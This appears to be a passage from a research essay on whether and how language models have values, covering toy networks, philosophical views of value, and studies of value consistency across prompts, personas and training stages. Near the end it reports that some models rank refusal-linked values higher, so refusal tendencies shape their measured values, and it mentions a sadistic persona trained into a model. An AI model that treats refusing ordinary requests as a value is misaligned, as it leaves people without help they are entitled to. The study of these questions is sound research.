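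Separating a model's goals from its planner is harder. Suppose the model adds a signal for compliance to its score for fairness, so that it recommends an unequal split whenever the user asks for one. Researchers could find both signals in the activations and see how they combine. But two researchers who agreed about every number in the network could still disagree about what the model values. One might say that it values fairness and obedience, and the other that it values only fairness and has a habit of obeying that interferes.

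The linking assumption therefore needs a criterion for which causes of a choice count as values. One option is to count only causes that persist across roles and conversations. By that criterion, a preference for harmful tasks that appears only when the model adopts a cruel persona would not be one of the model's values, even though it affects the model's choices.

### When two values are one

The two-neuron network could encode care c and fairness f separately and answer questions about each correctly, but add them together before giving advice, so that only their sum, concern, affects what it recommends. Whether care and fairness are one value or two for this network depends on what counts as a value.

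On one view, values are facts about internal mechanisms. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a common philosophical position, on which desires are evaluative representations that drive behaviour. Two apparent values then count as one if a single internal quantity drives the behaviour attributed to both. If care and fairness affect a network's advice only through their sum, for example, the network has two value concepts but acts on only one value. This view explains how two models with identical behaviour could have different values. It is harder to apply when a model spreads its evaluation over many directions, as Gemma may do, because no single quantity then drives the behaviour.

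Others hold that having a value means behaving in ways that make most sense if one has it. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a well-known version. The evidence is the agent's behaviour as a whole, including what it says and how it handles unfamiliar cases, so honesty need not be found at a particular place in the brain. Care and fairness are one value if treating them separately never makes better sense of what the agent does. Since the network's advice always trades a unit of care for a unit of fairness, an interpreter would say that the network understands two values and pursues one. This view can accommodate distributed mechanisms, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a problem for it, because the best interpretation depends on normative assumptions, and the ones people share about each other may not suit a language model.

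A more cautious view is that experiments identify structure only relative to the interventions researchers can make and the outcomes they can measure. Two values count as one, relative to a set of experiments, if no experiment in the set changes one without the other. For example, care and fairness count as one value if researchers record only the network's advice, but as two if they also record its answers to "Is this fair?" Adding experiments can split values but never merge them, so a reliable separation is permanent, while a failure to find one is provisional. Critics can object that the number of values a model has should not depend on a laboratory's equipment. The objection is fair if the view is about what values are, but not if it is only about what researchers can justifiably claim.

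On any of these views, choices in a single context are poor evidence of whether a network has distinct values. If the network scores options by a·c + b·f, where c and f measure an option's care and fairness, its choices reveal the weights a and b but always reflect the same blend of the two values. The values can be distinguished when their weights change independently. Suppose the weights on care and fairness are 1 and 1 in advice about families, but 0.2 and 1 in advice about court cases. No single blend explains both sets of choices, so the network must be using at least two values.

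Even this doesn't establish which two. With g = c + f for concern,

a·c + b·f = a·g + (b − a)·f,

so concern and fairness explain the same choices, with different weights. Behaviour across contexts can show how many independent factors move a model's choices, but the division into particular values remains open.

### Are expressed values consistent enough?

Such weights are meaningful only if a model is reasonably consistent. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2023 and 2024 a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, 300 times for each kind of prompt. With a plain prompt, the models answered inconsistently on items that measure the same value. GPT-4 ranked following rules first and caring for those close to you 18th, while people rank them 16th and first, respectively.

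The models' answers became much more like people's when the models were prompted to answer as a person with one particular value, such as protecting the natural environment. Values that people tend to hold together then also appeared together in the models' answers. A measure of how far the answers departed from the human pattern fell from a range of 0.42–0.92 to 0.10–0.23.

The missing pattern under the plain prompt is weak evidence that the models are inconsistent. Values can correlate only if the answers vary, and Rozen and colleagues report that answers to the plain prompt varied very little. A perfectly consistent person who took the questionnaire 300 times would show no correlations either. The conflicting answers about the same value are stronger evidence of inconsistency. The other prompt did produce the pattern, but this mainly shows that the models know which values go together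 and can play a person who holds them.

Choices between tasks look more stable, with a correlation of 0.94 between repeat runs, but that figure is for the default assistant. Among seven Gemma personas, including the default, no two sets of utilities had a correlation above 0.51. The probes carried over to some extent between personas. But when Gilg and colleagues instead trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, probes did not carry over between that character and the default assistant (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). What a model values may therefore be stable only within a given persona and version of the weights.

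*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracks the values that one open model, Olmo-3-7B, expressed at successive stages of training. The test has 43,960 queries, each setting two of 265 values against each other without naming them. The model's ranking of the values changed most when it learned to imitate example answers and when it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Safety-related values rose in the first stage and fell in the second.

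Many of the 265 values also moved together. In this test, favouring certain values often means refusing the request. Many of the 12 leading models had rankings that correlated strongly with this link to refusal. Claude models tended to rank refusal-linked values higher, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them lower. When the researchers built a version of the test with no refusals among its example answers, the correlation weakened but did not disappear. The value vectors also shared a large component. If training raises "trauma responsiveness" and "age and developmental appropriateness" together, the model may have come to weigh both values more heavily, but becoming more willing to refuse could produce the same rankings.
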